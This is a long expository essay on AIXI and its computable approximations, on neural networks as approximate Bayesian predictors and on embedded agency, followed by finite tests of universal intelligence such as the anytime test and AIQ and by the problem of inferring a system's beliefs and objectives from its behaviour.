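Mathematicians call a problem limit computable if some program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. The halting problem is limit computable, because one can guess that a program runs forever and change the guess if it stops. Limit computability is therefore a weak requirement, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that a normalised version of Solomonoff's predictor meets it. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI does not.

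One difficulty is that AIXI has to pick the best action, even when two actions have almost the same value. The estimates may then keep changing which action is ahead, and no finite amount of computation can distinguish an exact tie from a tiny difference. Leike and Hutter instead accept any action whose value is within some small amount ε of the best. An agent can then keep its current choice until another looks clearly better. Once its estimates are accurate enough, every switch is a real improvement of at least a certain size, so the switching has to stop. They prove that this version is limit computable even when the agent plans for an infinite future. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), they also give a limit-computable agent that, unlike AIXI, explores enough to be weakly asymptotically optimal.

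### AIXItl and MC-AIXI-CTW

Hutter's bounded version of AIXI, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. A program could be selected just because its estimate is too high, so AIXItl first searches for proofs and keeps only the programs that provably never overestimate their reward. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. Measured by these estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any other program that has such a proof and stays within the same limits.

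Choosing each action takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. If programs are 100 bits long, the length of only about thirteen typed characters, there are about 1.3 × 10^30 candidates. A computer that performed 10^18 steps a second and ran each candidate for only one step would need about 40,000 years per action.

More computing power helps little, because each extra bit of program length doubles the work. *From AGI to ASI* conservatively estimates that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, grows about tenfold a year. If all of that growth went to AIXItl, its programs could get a little over three bits longer each year, or about four characters longer in a decade.

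In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues, including Hutter, published MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent that an ordinary computer could run. It replaces the universal mixture with a mixture of context trees, which predict the next bit from the last few bits. One tree might use only the last bit, while another also uses the bit before it whenever the last bit was 0. With a maximum depth of five bits, there are 458,330 such trees. The context tree weighting algorithm (CTW) averages over all of them exactly and gives smaller trees more weight. This is fast because the trees share branches, so each new bit changes the counts at only six points.

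The other half of the agent replaces full planning with sampling. It simulates many possible futures, favoring actions that have done well so far, and averages the rewards. This avoids the trillion histories that a full plan for twenty lever pulls would have to consider.

The same agent learned several small games by trial and error, without being told the rules. It came close to the best possible results in simple mazes, noughts and crosses, and a form of poker with three cards. In a version of Pac-Man where it could see only its immediate surroundings, it learned to find food and avoid ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts when a power pill made that worthwhile.

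MC-AIXI-CTW showed that AIXI's design works when the set of hypotheses is small enough. But as Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Universal Predictors*, CTW is universal only for sources that depend on a limited number of recent symbols. If an environment shows a password and requires it later, when it is no longer among those recent symbols, none of the agent's hypotheses fits. *From AGI to ASI*, which Hutter co-wrote, acknowledges that this line of theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

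### Training as approximate Bayesian prediction

The newer argument is that large neural networks already approximate the ideal predictor, although nobody programmed them to use Bayes' rule. It starts from log-loss, which developers minimise when they train language models. The average log-loss is the log-perplexity, which Pachocki proposed using to compare these models.

Suppose someone trains a network on records of many levers like the new one in the earlier example. Half the levers pay with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2, and the records don't show which is which. Among the records that begin with a payout, the second pull pays 68% of the time. Predicting 0.68 after a first payout therefore minimizes the network's average loss, so the network can learn this prediction just by fitting the records. Bayes' rule gave the same probability for the new lever.

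For any set of tasks, the predictor with the lowest possible average loss is the Bayesian mixture whose prior matches the probability of each task in training. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, call a network trained this way an amortised Bayesian predictor. The heavy computation happens once, during training. The network's weights then stay fixed, and it adapts to each new sequence through its working memory.

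Getting Solomonoff's predictor this way requires the right training data. Grau-Moya and colleagues feed random bits into a universal computer as programs and train networks on the outputs. Short programs turn up more often, so the outputs follow the universal prior. Because programs may run forever, the researchers limit their length and running time, and prove that the resulting distribution approaches the universal prior as the limits rise. A network trained on this data would converge to Solomonoff's predictor if it could represent that predictor and if training could find it, but the researchers call these assumptions unrealistic.

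The experiments are encouraging on a small scale. CTW calculates the best possible predictions for sources with a limited memory, so the researchers could compare the networks' predictions with CTW's. The largest Transformers (the architecture behind most language models) and the largest LSTMs (an older type of network) matched CTW on sequences of 256 symbols. The Transformers failed badly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, although CTW works at any length. They had evidently learned to give the right answers under their training conditions, but not a method that works on longer sequences.

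No such check is possible for the universal prior itself. On data from random programs, larger networks predicted better, and all of them beat a baseline calculated from the programs that produced the data, though Grau-Moya and colleagues describe this baseline as rather loose. Transformers trained only on this data also became slightly more accurate on tasks such as reversing strings. The researchers say they cannot guarantee that their networks have Solomonoff's universality.

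Language models learn from human writing, not from random programs. Genewein and colleagues justify this with a theorem from the earlier paper, which shows that one can favour interesting programs over uniformly random ones and still get a universal prior. The result is the ordinary universal prior of a different reference machine. A simple rule for choosing programs produced 137 times as many interesting ones. On this view, collecting human text amounts to choosing a reference machine that suits people. But the theorem requires every possible program to keep some probability, and no finite collection of text ensures that. Genewein and colleagues grant that human data doesn't cover the outputs of all computable programs.

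They also cite evidence from compression, since a good predictor can be used to store data in fewer bits. Chinchilla 70B, a language model trained on text, compressed images to 48.0% of their original size, compared with 61.7% for the specialised image format PNG. It compressed speech to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for the specialised audio format FLAC. This suggests that the model had learned patterns that are not specific to text. However, Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of the whole program, and the program that restores the images includes the model. With the model's size included, one gigabyte of images takes up about 140 gigabytes when compressed.

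### When a small average error hides a large one

Real training gets close to the best average loss at most. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask how much of Solomonoff's guarantee survives. Let w be the prior weight of the true environment, and let η (eta) be the number of bits by which a predictor's total expected loss exceeds that of the ideal mixture. They prove that its total squared error in that environment is at most about

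1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

The first term is essentially Solomonoff's bound and grows slowly. The second can be enormous, because w halves with each extra bit of complexity.

Their proof that the second term is unavoidable uses a predictor with a single flaw. Suppose one environment always begins with a pattern that the ideal mixture gives a probability of 2^(−30), about one in a billion. The flawed predictor copies the mixture everywhere else, but after that pattern it tosses a coin for each of the next million predictions. Each toss adds at most one bit of loss on average, and the pattern is so unlikely under the mixture that the predictor's total expected loss is only about 0.001 bits worse than ideal. But in the environment where the pattern always appears, it guesses at random a million times, while the ideal predictor would make a few dozen mistakes at most.

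Averaged over environments in proportion to the prior, the excess error is only of order η. Li and Teng think this helps to explain why models do well on benchmarks overall and badly in rare cases. The proof shows that such predictors exist, not that training produces them, so it doesn't establish how common these failures are in practice. But it does show that a predictor with a low average loss can still do badly on a particular complex task, much as an agent with an almost perfect Legg-Hutter score can still do badly at a particular job. As a remedy, Li and Teng suggest training on more examples of rare tasks that matter. Raising the environment's weight from 2^(−30) to 2^(−10) would cut the second term from about a million to about one.

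Their result also shows that Genewein and colleagues' formula for a model's loss isn't exact. The formula adds unavoidable randomness, the universal predictor's own error, and the gap between the model and the universal predictor. The sum can differ from the loss because the gap is averaged over the whole prior, whereas the loss occurs in one environment. For the flawed predictor, the three parts would add up to about 30 bits, although its actual loss is around a million bits.

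*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) also objects to a construction by Wan and Mei, who turn a trained model into a family of programs that reproduce a given text. Solomonoff's sum already includes these programs, so their combined weight can't exceed the universal prior's, and it rises as the model improves. But their share of the total can rise and still be small. If an improvement in the model raised it from 1% to 2%, programs outside the family would still hold 98% of the weight. The paper allows that a trained network may contain a bounded approximation to universal prediction, but denies that a low loss proves this.

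A perfectly trained network provably matches the Bayesian mixture over its training tasks, and experiments have confirmed a close match for simple sources. It remains a conjecture that today's language models come close to Solomonoff's predictor. Genewein and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the conjecture, say the gap is still large and will never reach zero.

### From prediction to action

A predictor that learns from other people's decisions can go wrong when it starts making its own. Suppose an expert knows whether the new lever is good and pulls it only if it is. A network trained on recordings of the expert learns that pulling the new lever pays out with probability 0.8. If the network then pulls the lever at random, it treats its own pull as evidence that the lever is good and predicts 0.8, when the right probability is still 0.5. Even a long run of failures won't correct the mistake,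 because every new lever pulled in the recordings was good.

Genewein and colleagues call this a causal delusion. In their view, an agent has to treat its own actions as choices rather than evidence about the world, and update only on what happens next. Pedro Ortega has extended Solomonoff's theory in this way and proved that the agent's actions differ substantially from the target behaviour only a finite number of times. Nobody has yet tested the proposal in practice.

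AIXI handles actions correctly, but it plans by searching through all possible futures. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed an alternative, Self-AIXI, in 2023. Besides its mixture over environments, this agent has a mixture over policies, which it uses to predict its own future actions. For each action, it estimates the total reward it would get by taking that action now and then behaving as it predicts. It takes the action with the highest estimate and updates its prediction of itself.

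In the two-lever problem with two pulls, suppose Self-AIXI expects to go back to the familiar lever if the new one fails. If it is certain that it would stay with the new lever after a payout, trying the new lever first is worth 1.115, the same as AIXI's best plan. If it expects to go back to the familiar lever even after a payout, trying the new lever first is worth only 1.05, so it chooses the familiar lever, which is worth 1.10 over the two pulls. It explores only if it thinks there is at least a 77% chance that it would stay with the new lever after a payout. An agent that never tries the new lever gets no evidence about what it would do after a payout.

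Genewein and colleagues report a proof that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's as its experience grows. The result holds only in the limit, so it doesn't rule out an early failure to explore like this one.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, go further and drop the model of the environment. Their agent, AIQI, predicts the total reward that will follow an action without predicting the observations along the way. They prove that its value eventually comes within a small margin of the best possible, provided its hypotheses meet a "grain of truth" condition, roughly that the truth is among them. *From AGI to ASI* concludes from the two results that a good enough predictor could do most of what AIXI does. This claim concerns idealised agents with idealised predictors, and it doesn't show how well a language model would do.

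There is some evidence that training can build planning into a network. Genewein and colleagues describe a Transformer that learned to evaluate chess positions from 10 million games, using values supplied by the chess program Stockfish. Without any explicit search, it solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per move. But they also cite tests in which leading language models could explain how to play noughts and crosses perfectly and then failed to do it. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that newer models are much better at acting on what they know, but a high score doesn't show whether they plan anything like AIXI does.

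### Knowing every logical consequence

More computing power would narrow many of these gaps. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) points out that the ideal also assumes an agent knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, and more computing power would not remove that assumption. If A implies B, probability theory requires B to be at least as probable as A, and it requires every theorem to have probability 1. The definition of π determines all its digits, so an ideal agent is certain of the 50th digit without calculating it. Someone who doesn't know that digit might sensibly give each possibility a probability of 0.1. By the Dutch book standard this is an error, because a bookmaker who calculates the digit can sell that person bets that are sure to lose.

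The assumption affects ordinary decisions as well. A chess player who knows the rules has all the information needed to play perfectly and lacks only the calculation. Bayes' rule describes how to learn from observations, but it doesn't cover working out the consequences of existing beliefs. AIXI never has to work these out, because its definition assumes that the output of each of its programs is available from the start. A real agent can calculate more on a faster machine, but some questions will always take more time than it has, and it needs sensible probabilities for those too.

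In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Their algorithm treats each probability as a price in a betting market, where a ticket might pay a dollar if the billionth digit of π is 7. The traders are computer programs, and the algorithm sets prices so that no reasonably fast trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A trader that exploits the even spread of π's digits will profit if such tickets keep selling for much more or less than 10 cents, so their prices settle near 10 cents long before anyone works out the digits. Once someone works out a digit, the price of each ticket on it moves to a dollar or to zero.

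This sensibly weakens the Dutch book standard. An agent no longer has to be safe from every possible bookmaker, only from unlimited exploitation by those whose strategies can be computed efficiently. Unlike AIXI, the algorithm is computable, though far too slow to be practical. Its guarantees apply in the long run, with no indication of when the prices become reliable. It also provides beliefs but no rule for acting on them, and Everitt and colleagues only hope that a theory of decisions could follow.

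### An agent that is part of its world

AIXI's hypotheses cover all computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable. As *From AGI to ASI* acknowledges, the hypotheses therefore exclude any environment that contains AIXI. They also exclude any environment that contains another AIXI. The agent is also separate from its world, exchanging actions for observations through a fixed channel. A robot's computer is part of the robot's environment, so the robot's own actions can damage it.

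Bounded versions also can't include themselves among the programs they consider. A predictor that runs every program of up to 20 bits for 1,000 steps needs about two billion steps in total, far more than the 1,000 it allows each program. A computer twice as fast could run each program for 2,000 steps, but the predictor would then need about four billion. Faster hardware therefore doesn't let a predictor simulate an equally powerful one that is trying to simulate it.

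This matters when two such agents meet. Suppose each shows one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. If neither acted at random and both could predict each other perfectly, each would choose the winning side, which is impossible because only one of them can win.

In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and colleagues found a way around this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. When asked whether a program outputs 1 with a probability above one half, the oracle must answer yes if the probability is higher and no if it is lower, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly one half. Suppose a program asks this question about itself, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always said yes, the program would always output 0, and if it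 always said no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be false. If the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random. In the coin game, the same device leads both players to choose at random.

Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to build a version of AIXI that is part of the world it models. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent itself, so it predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Because the oracle can describe other agents of the same kind, the true universe can be among the hypotheses, and the agents' predictions of one another become consistent. Meulemans and colleagues prove that these agents eventually make near-optimal choices given their own beliefs, including their beliefs about how similar they are to one another.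 In a prisoner's dilemma against its copy, such an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do.

Ortega's approach forbids an agent from treating its own actions as evidence. Forbidding this seems right in some cases, and allowing it seems right in others. The network that learned from an expert's recordings makes a mistake when it takes its own pull as evidence, because the expert knew something that the network doesn't. But an agent that faces its exact copy does get real evidence from its own action, because both run the same program. A theory of embedded agents has to tell the two situations apart, and an agent that starts with a poor model of itself may not be able to. No ordinary computer can implement a reflective oracle either, so although the framework makes the ideal agent part of its own world, it doesn't make the agent any easier to build.

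### Is an unreachable limit a useful definition?

Defenders of the ideal say that a limit can guide research even if nobody reaches it. *From AGI to ASI* compares the AIXI framework with thermodynamics, which isn't a guide to building a modern engine. Engineers can, however, use thermodynamics to calculate an engine's maximum efficiency. An engine that runs between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half of its heat into work, so a designer whose engine manages 35% knows how much room for improvement is left. But nobody can calculate AIXI's maximum score, or how far any system falls short of it.

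The comparison with the limit on engines works much better for narrow problems, where the Bayesian ideal serves the same purpose. CTW gives the best possible predictions for sources with a limited memory, so Grau-Moya and colleagues could tell that their large networks had almost no room to improve on short sequences and a great deal on long ones.

Critics reply that AIXI does not describe the intelligence of a limited agent. An engine that gets closer to the thermodynamic limit does the same job with less waste, but an agent with little memory may need a different strategy from one with plenty. For example, suppose a courier's deliveries alternate monthly between two districts. If the courier can remember only one route, the best strategy is to relearn a route every month, while a courier who could remember both would soon have nothing left to learn.

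In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue that every real agent is like the first courier. They model an agent as a small part of a computation that also runs its environment, much as a pattern of cells can act as a computer inside Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells turn on and off by simple rules. The environment has more capacity than an agent inside it, however large the agent becomes. In their setting, an agent that stops learning does worse than it could, partly because their chosen objective directly rewards continual adaptation. With another objective, such as keeping a room at 20 degrees, a small agent might learn all it needs and stop.

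Russell's bounded optimality, whose standard is the best program for a given machine, avoids the problem because that standard changes with the hardware. It also shows when AIXI is a good guide. In the parcel-sorting example, the exact method was useless on the slow machine and the best choice on the fast one, so the ideal was informative once the machine could run the exact method in time. Today's computers can do exact Bayesian calculation for problems like levers and short Markov sequences, but not for most of the work that people do. For that work, the ideal is little help in choosing between two programs that both fall far short of it.

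## Can a finite test measure universal intelligence?

The Legg-Hutter score adds up an agent's results in every computable environment, so nobody can measure it directly. Legg and Hutter present it as a definition, not a test. A direct test would need infinitely many environments, the exact Kolmogorov complexity of each, and unlimited time.

The infinite number of environments is the least serious of these problems, because the weights add up to no more than 1 and no environment gives a total reward above 1. A tester who had covered all but 0.01 of the weight would know the score to within 0.01, whatever the agent did in the remaining environments.

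The weights are harder to calculate. Any program that generates an environment gives an upper limit on the environment's complexity, but a shorter program might exist, and no method can always rule that out. Even approximations take a lot of computation. The C-test, a 1998 test of continuing sequences, also needed complexity values. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) reports that calculating the complexity of one 15-symbol program for the C-test meant running over 2 trillion programs.

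A finite test may end before an environment gives its reward. An environment that gives no reward for a million cycles and then gives a reward of 1 looks the same after a thousand cycles as one that never gives any.

### Where the weight falls

Legg and Hutter suggest that a tester could either draw environments at random or start with the shortest programs and work up, since short programs contribute by far the most to the total. This weighting makes the score easier to estimate but less informative, because an agent can rank first almost entirely on its results in simple environments, as agent L did when the games outweighed bookkeeping and scheduling.

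Drawing environments at random doesn't avoid this problem. A particular environment that takes 40 bits to describe comes up about once in 1.1 trillion draws, so a test with 10,000 draws has roughly one chance in 110 million of including it. Most paid jobs take far more than 40 bits to describe. The test may well include some complex environments, but it will almost never include the one that a given employer cares about.

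### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, changed the definition so that a person, an animal or a program could take a test based on it. These are the main changes:

- Complex environments count for more than they do in the Legg-Hutter score.
- The measure of complexity is one that a computer can calculate.
- Every environment must distinguish between agents, react immediately to what they do, and be balanced, so that acting at random earns nothing on average.
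- Time can count, so that the test suits both very slow and very fast subjects.
- The environments adapt to the subject's level.

The test is called "anytime" because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still have a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

Adapting the test to the subject helps most with the problem of weight, because capable subjects all do equally well in simple environments and weak subjects all do equally badly in complex ones. An optician similarly shows smaller letters when someone reads a line correctly and larger ones when they can't.

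In the environments designed for the test, an agent also can't get stuck in a state where its rewards stay good or bad whatever it does. This excludes the permanent hell on which the dogmatic prior relies, and it prevents one unlucky move from spoiling a whole session. However, it also means the test can't measure caution, because an agent that tries everything once loses little in these environments but might be killed doing the same in a chemistry laboratory.

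### People against a simple learning program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified version of the test to 20 people from a university department and to Q-learning, a standard program that estimates how much reward each action eventually brings in each situation. In each of the seven exercises, the subject moves between coloured squares, with three squares in the easiest exercise and nine in the last. Two figures, Good and Evil, also move around, repeating a fixed pattern. Good leaves rewards on the squares it visits and Evil leaves penalties, and the subject has to work out which is which. The exercises allow 350 moves in total, which takes about 23 minutes at four seconds per move.

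Rewards ranged from −1 to 1. People averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, a difference that is not statistically significant. The reported statistics are compatible with anything from a human lead of about 0.05 to a Q-learning lead of about 0.09. The sample was small, but large enough to make a big human advantage on this test unlikely.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, and they concluded that the test was probably not general enough. Their doubt was well founded, because they had left out speed and adaptation to the subject, and Good and Evil followed random strings of moves instead of the output of arbitrary programs. They had also chosen Q-learning's settings by trying 400 combinations on similar environments. Legg and Veness suspect that simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people. People's experience of the world certainly gives them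 little help in predicting such patterns.

However, the result looked wrong because people didn't win. The master's thesis *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (Insa Cabrera, 2011) makes this an explicit check, in which the gap between two kinds of subject on the test should match the real gap one expects. This brings back the human standard that a universal test was supposed to do without. Legg and Hutter thought it possible that some learning algorithms would outscore people over all computable environments. If some do, a correct test would fail the thesis's check.

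### Random programs as environments

Legg and Veness's test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), stays closer to the original score. It generates programs at random and uses each as an environment. Shorter programs come up more often, as the universal prior requires, so the tester can average the agent's results without calculating any environment's complexity. All programs that produce the same environment add to its weight, not only the shortest.

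The programs are in BF, a language with eight instructions, to which Legg and Veness added a ninth that produces random symbols. In each cycle, the program can read the agent's recent actions, and it writes an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. The test discards any program that needs more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, but about 90% of programs stay within the limit. A random bit determines whether the test flips the sign of all the program's rewards, so that an agent acting at random scores zero on average.

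Sampling also lets a finite test estimate a score over infinitely many environments. If the score is an average reward per cycle on a 200-point scale, an estimate from 10,000 random programs will be within about two points of the true average 95% of the time.

Legg and Veness compared six agents. When each environment ran for 100,000 cycles, they ranked as follows, with the lowest score first:

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
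|---|---|
| Random | At random |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Q-learning in its simplest form |
| Q(λ) | Q-learning that also gives credit for a reward to earlier actions |
| HLQ(λ) | The same, but it adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Predicts with a mixture of context trees and plans by simulating possible futures |

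This is the order Legg and Veness expected, and it supports the score a little better than the earlier ranking of toy agents, which rested on argument alone. But in shorter runs MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn, while the other agents kept their order. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations steadily raised its score. Letting it use more of its recent history helped up to a depth of eight and then made no clear difference.

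No person could take the test in this form. At four seconds per action, a single run of 100,000 cycles would take 111 hours without a break, and 10,000 runs would take about 127 years. AIQ can rank learning programs, but these runs can't show how a person would score.

Almost 40% of the usable programs had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more, because there are a great many long programs even though each is improbable. The score therefore does not depend only on simple environments, but it is much less clear that the long programs resemble the complex tasks people care about. Legg and Veness looked at a variety of the programs and found those with fewer than five symbols not very interesting and many with about 30 incomprehensible.

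To save time, the test runs more programs of the kinds on which an agent's results vary most. For HLQ(λ), this halved the share of programs with ten symbols or fewer, to 20%. The final score is then calculated with these short programs at their original weight.

### One reference machine

In theory, a suitable reference machine can rank almost any agent highest. Legg and Veness tested only one reference machine, BF, with minor changes. They used 2, 10 and 20 symbols on the program's tape instead of 5, made the observations longer, swapped the order of observation and reward, and raised the limit on computation. The results were qualitatively the same each time.

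All of these machines still run BF. Legg and Veness point out that a machine based on Lisp, which is built around lists, would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists. One based on Prolog, which works with logical rules, would give more weight to environments that follow such rules, so an agent that is good at logic might rank higher. They describe the dependence on the machine as perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the measure, and their own result as one data point. The first machine they tried gave a sensible order, which is encouraging. But the six agents differ greatly in sophistication, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether two agents of similar ability would keep their order on a different machine.

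### Can any procedure certify AGI?

Majumdar makes a more general objection. He claims to prove that no computable procedure can certify AGI, even when the tasks, their weights, the scoring and the budget are all fixed. The proof uses Rice's theorem of 1953, under which no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have it or none does.

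Suppose an agent starts by searching the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and becomes an excellent bookkeeper only if it finds one. An examiner has to know whether such a number exists to certify this agent from its code. Any other search could replace this one, and because of the halting problem, no method can judge all the resulting agents.

The theorem assumes a certifier that judges agents from their code, always reaches a verdict, and never makes a mistake, for every possible agent, including those designed to defeat it. An examiner who wants to know whether one particular system can do bookkeeping doesn't need a certifier that meets any of these requirements.

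The proof also probably fails for Majumdar's own definition, because he gives every agent a limited budget. If the agent above has an hour, the examiner can run it for an hour and see whether it does any bookkeeping. With a finite list of tasks, computable scoring and a fixed limit on computation, an examiner could in principle run every task to the end for every possible outcome of the agent's random choices. Rice's theorem is about programs without such a limit. Some version of the result may hold for infinitely many tasks, but it would need a different proof.

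Most claims based on tests are statistical. Suppose an examiner draws 1,000 tasks at random from an agreed distribution and the agent passes 950. Its true pass rate is then probably between 93.5% and 96.2%. Intervals calculated this way miss the true rate about one time in 20, so the examiner knows the risk of being wrong without having to look at the agent's code.

Majumdar argues separately that no finite set of observations can settle whether an agent is AGI for every possible distribution of tasks. His proof compares a distribution on which the agent meets the definition with one on which it fails more often than the definition allows. Suppose the definition allows 5% failures, and the agent never fails on tasks from the first distribution but fails on 6% of tasks from the second. An examiner who draws 1,000 tasks from the second would see no failures only about once in 10^27 attempts,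 so these two cases are easy to tell apart.

The claim is nearly right for agents very close to the limit. Estimating a failure rate of about 5% to within one percentage point takes around 1,800 tasks, and to within a hundredth of a point, around 18 million. Sampling error would matter in a dispute over whether a system does 51% or 49% of valuable work, but not if the system does 10%.

Another of his theorems actually helps to explain when a test is trustworthy. Suppose an agent has practised on n tasks, and its results on each task lie between 0 and 1. On average, the gap between its results on those tasks and its results on new ones from the same distribution is at most

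√(2I ÷ n)

where I measures how much information about those particular tasks the agent has retained. If the agent has practised on 10,000 tasks and I is 50, the gap is at most 0.1. If I is 5,000, the formula allows a gap of 1 and guarantees nothing. For an agent that has never encountered the tasks, I is zero and the test is accurate on average. Majumdar concludes that a small I makes test results unreliable as evidence of broad ability, but this seems to read the inequality backwards, because a small I means a small gap.

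He also concludes that a self-improving AI system can't safely rely on certifying its own successors. That is true if it needs a perfect verdict on every possible successor, but it could still test each one on a sample of tasks, as human developers do.

### Practical tests are samples too

Statistical claims depend on drawing tasks at random from the right distribution. AIQ can do this because its program generator defines the distribution. Nobody has a complete list of economically valuable work to draw from, so practical tests tend to use tasks that are easy to write down and mark. A pass rate with a narrow margin of error then applies to tasks like those on the test, but adding more tasks of the same kind won't show whether it applies to a whole job.

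The answers to a fixed test can also leak. A model that has memorised them has a large I in Majumdar's inequality, and its score may be a poor guide to how it handles new questions. Even without a leak, better results may show only that designers understand the tasks better, as Insa Cabrera argued in 2011. AIQ is safer because it can generate new programs for every agent. As with ARC-AGI-3, though, a developer could still train a system on many similar environments.

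A fixed test may also contain errors. If the answer key is wrong for 10 questions out of 100, a system that answers everything correctly scores 90, and one that scores 97 has probably seen the key. These errors matter most when the best systems score near the top, since the remaining differences between them may reflect how well they reproduce the mistakes. AIQ has no answer key, because the environment's rewards determine what counts as success.

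Even a faultless test cannot reliably distinguish between systems near the top of the scale. On 100 tasks, a system that fails one time in a hundred has a 37% chance of a perfect score, and a system that fails one time in a thousand has a 90% chance. If each were then used for a million tasks, the first would fail about 10,000 times and the second about 1,000.

Test designers can respond by making the tasks harder, but only up to a point if people are supposed to pass. An early example is CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated programs. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wrote in 2010 that programs kept learning to read each new version. They predicted that within 10 or 20 years the puzzles would have to be so hard that people would need several attempts.

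Even a secure and accurate test may not predict performance at work. Legg and Hutter note that IQ scores predict people's school results well. But Insa-Cabrera and colleagues cite earlier research showing that fairly simple programs could do well on IQ tests, and nobody would expect those programs to do well at school. People who can solve the puzzles also have many other abilities that a program may lack, so a test that works for humans may fail to place humans and machines on one scale. Chen complains that the media still use IQ tests and college entrance exams to compare AI systems with people.

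Practical tests can, in principle, overcome this problem. Researchers can check whether systems that score higher later do the job better. Psychologists came to trust IQ tests this way. It is harder to say what an AIQ score should predict, apart from results on more random programs.

Legg and Veness suggest that the two kinds of test could be brought together by using a complicated reference machine that resembles the real world. Short programs on such a machine might describe a kitchen or an office, and each problem would appear in the test as often as it does in reality. They note that this machine would be much harder to develop than a simple one. Its builders would also have to find out how often each problem occurs, information that the definitions based on economically valuable work also lack.

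## Can behaviour show that a system updates as a Bayesian toward a fixed objective?

A high test score doesn't show that a system holds probabilities, updates them by Bayes' rule and pursues a single objective. An observer who sees only the system's actions has to infer its beliefs and objective together, and many combinations of the two lead to the same actions.

### A refused bet

Suppose a system refuses a bet in which it would win or lose 10. It could be refusing because it thinks a loss is more likely than a win. It could also think a win is 60% likely but count losses double, so that it compares an expected gain of 0.6 × 10 = 6 with an expected loss of 0.4 × 20 = 8.

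Offering the opposite side of the bet distinguishes the two systems, but changing the stakes of the original bet doesn't. The system that counts losses double accepts the original bet once the possible win exceeds 13.33, because at that point its expected gain (0.6 × 13.33) equals its doubled expected loss of 8. A system that values money in simple proportion and puts the chance of a win at 3/7 (about 43%) starts accepting at the same point. When offered the opposite side at even stakes, the 43% system accepts, while the other refuses because its expected gain is 4 and its doubled expected loss is 12.

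But another explanation fits even that result. Suppose the bet is on rain, and the system manages money for an umbrella shop. It thinks rain is 60% likely, but extra money is worth half as much to the shop on wet days, when sales are good. For a bet that wins 10 if it rains and loses 10 if it doesn't, the expected gain in value to the shop is 0.6 × 5 = 3 and the expected loss is 0.4 × 10 = 4. The ratio is the same as for the 43% system, so the two agree about every bet for or against rain, at any stakes. Watching them learn doesn't distinguish them either, because a forecast that is twice as likely before rain as before a dry day changes the ratio from 3:4 to 6:4 for both.

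Savage's theory gets a unique set of probabilities from an agent's choices because it assumes that a result is worth the same to the agent in every state of the world, and the agent's bets on an event such as rain can't be used to test that assumption.

### When acting like a Bayesian is automatic

If the objective can be anything, every policy is optimal for some objective. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) constructs one by setting the reward to 1 for whatever action the policy takes and 0 for any other. Under this construction, even an agent that always pulls the lever with the lowest average payout maximises its reward. The claim that a system maximises expected reward therefore rules out no behaviour unless we restrict what the reward can depend on, for example to payouts alone.

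Even with the objective fixed, a great deal of behaviour counts as Bayesian. Under the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1930s and 1940s, if there are finitely many states and actions, every decision rule that no other rule dominates has the highest expected value for some prior. Dominitz and Manski define an action as dominated if another does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. They report near-consensus that a decision maker should discard such actions.

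In the original two-lever problem with one pull left, the familiar lever pays with probability 0.55 and the new one with probability 0.8 or 0.2. Neither lever dominates the other, and the familiar one is the better choice for any agent that thinks the new one is less than 58% likely to be the 0.8 kind. An observer who sees an agent pull the familiar lever learns no more about its beliefs than that its estimate is below 58%.

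The theorem also includes rules that choose at random. For example, suppose a third lever pays with probability 0.6 if the new lever is good and 0.45 if it is bad. Neither of the other levers dominates it alone, but a mixture of them does. Pulling the new lever one time in five, and the familiar one otherwise, pays with probability 0.6 in the good case and 0.48 in the bad case. As the theorem requires, no prior makes the third lever the best choice.

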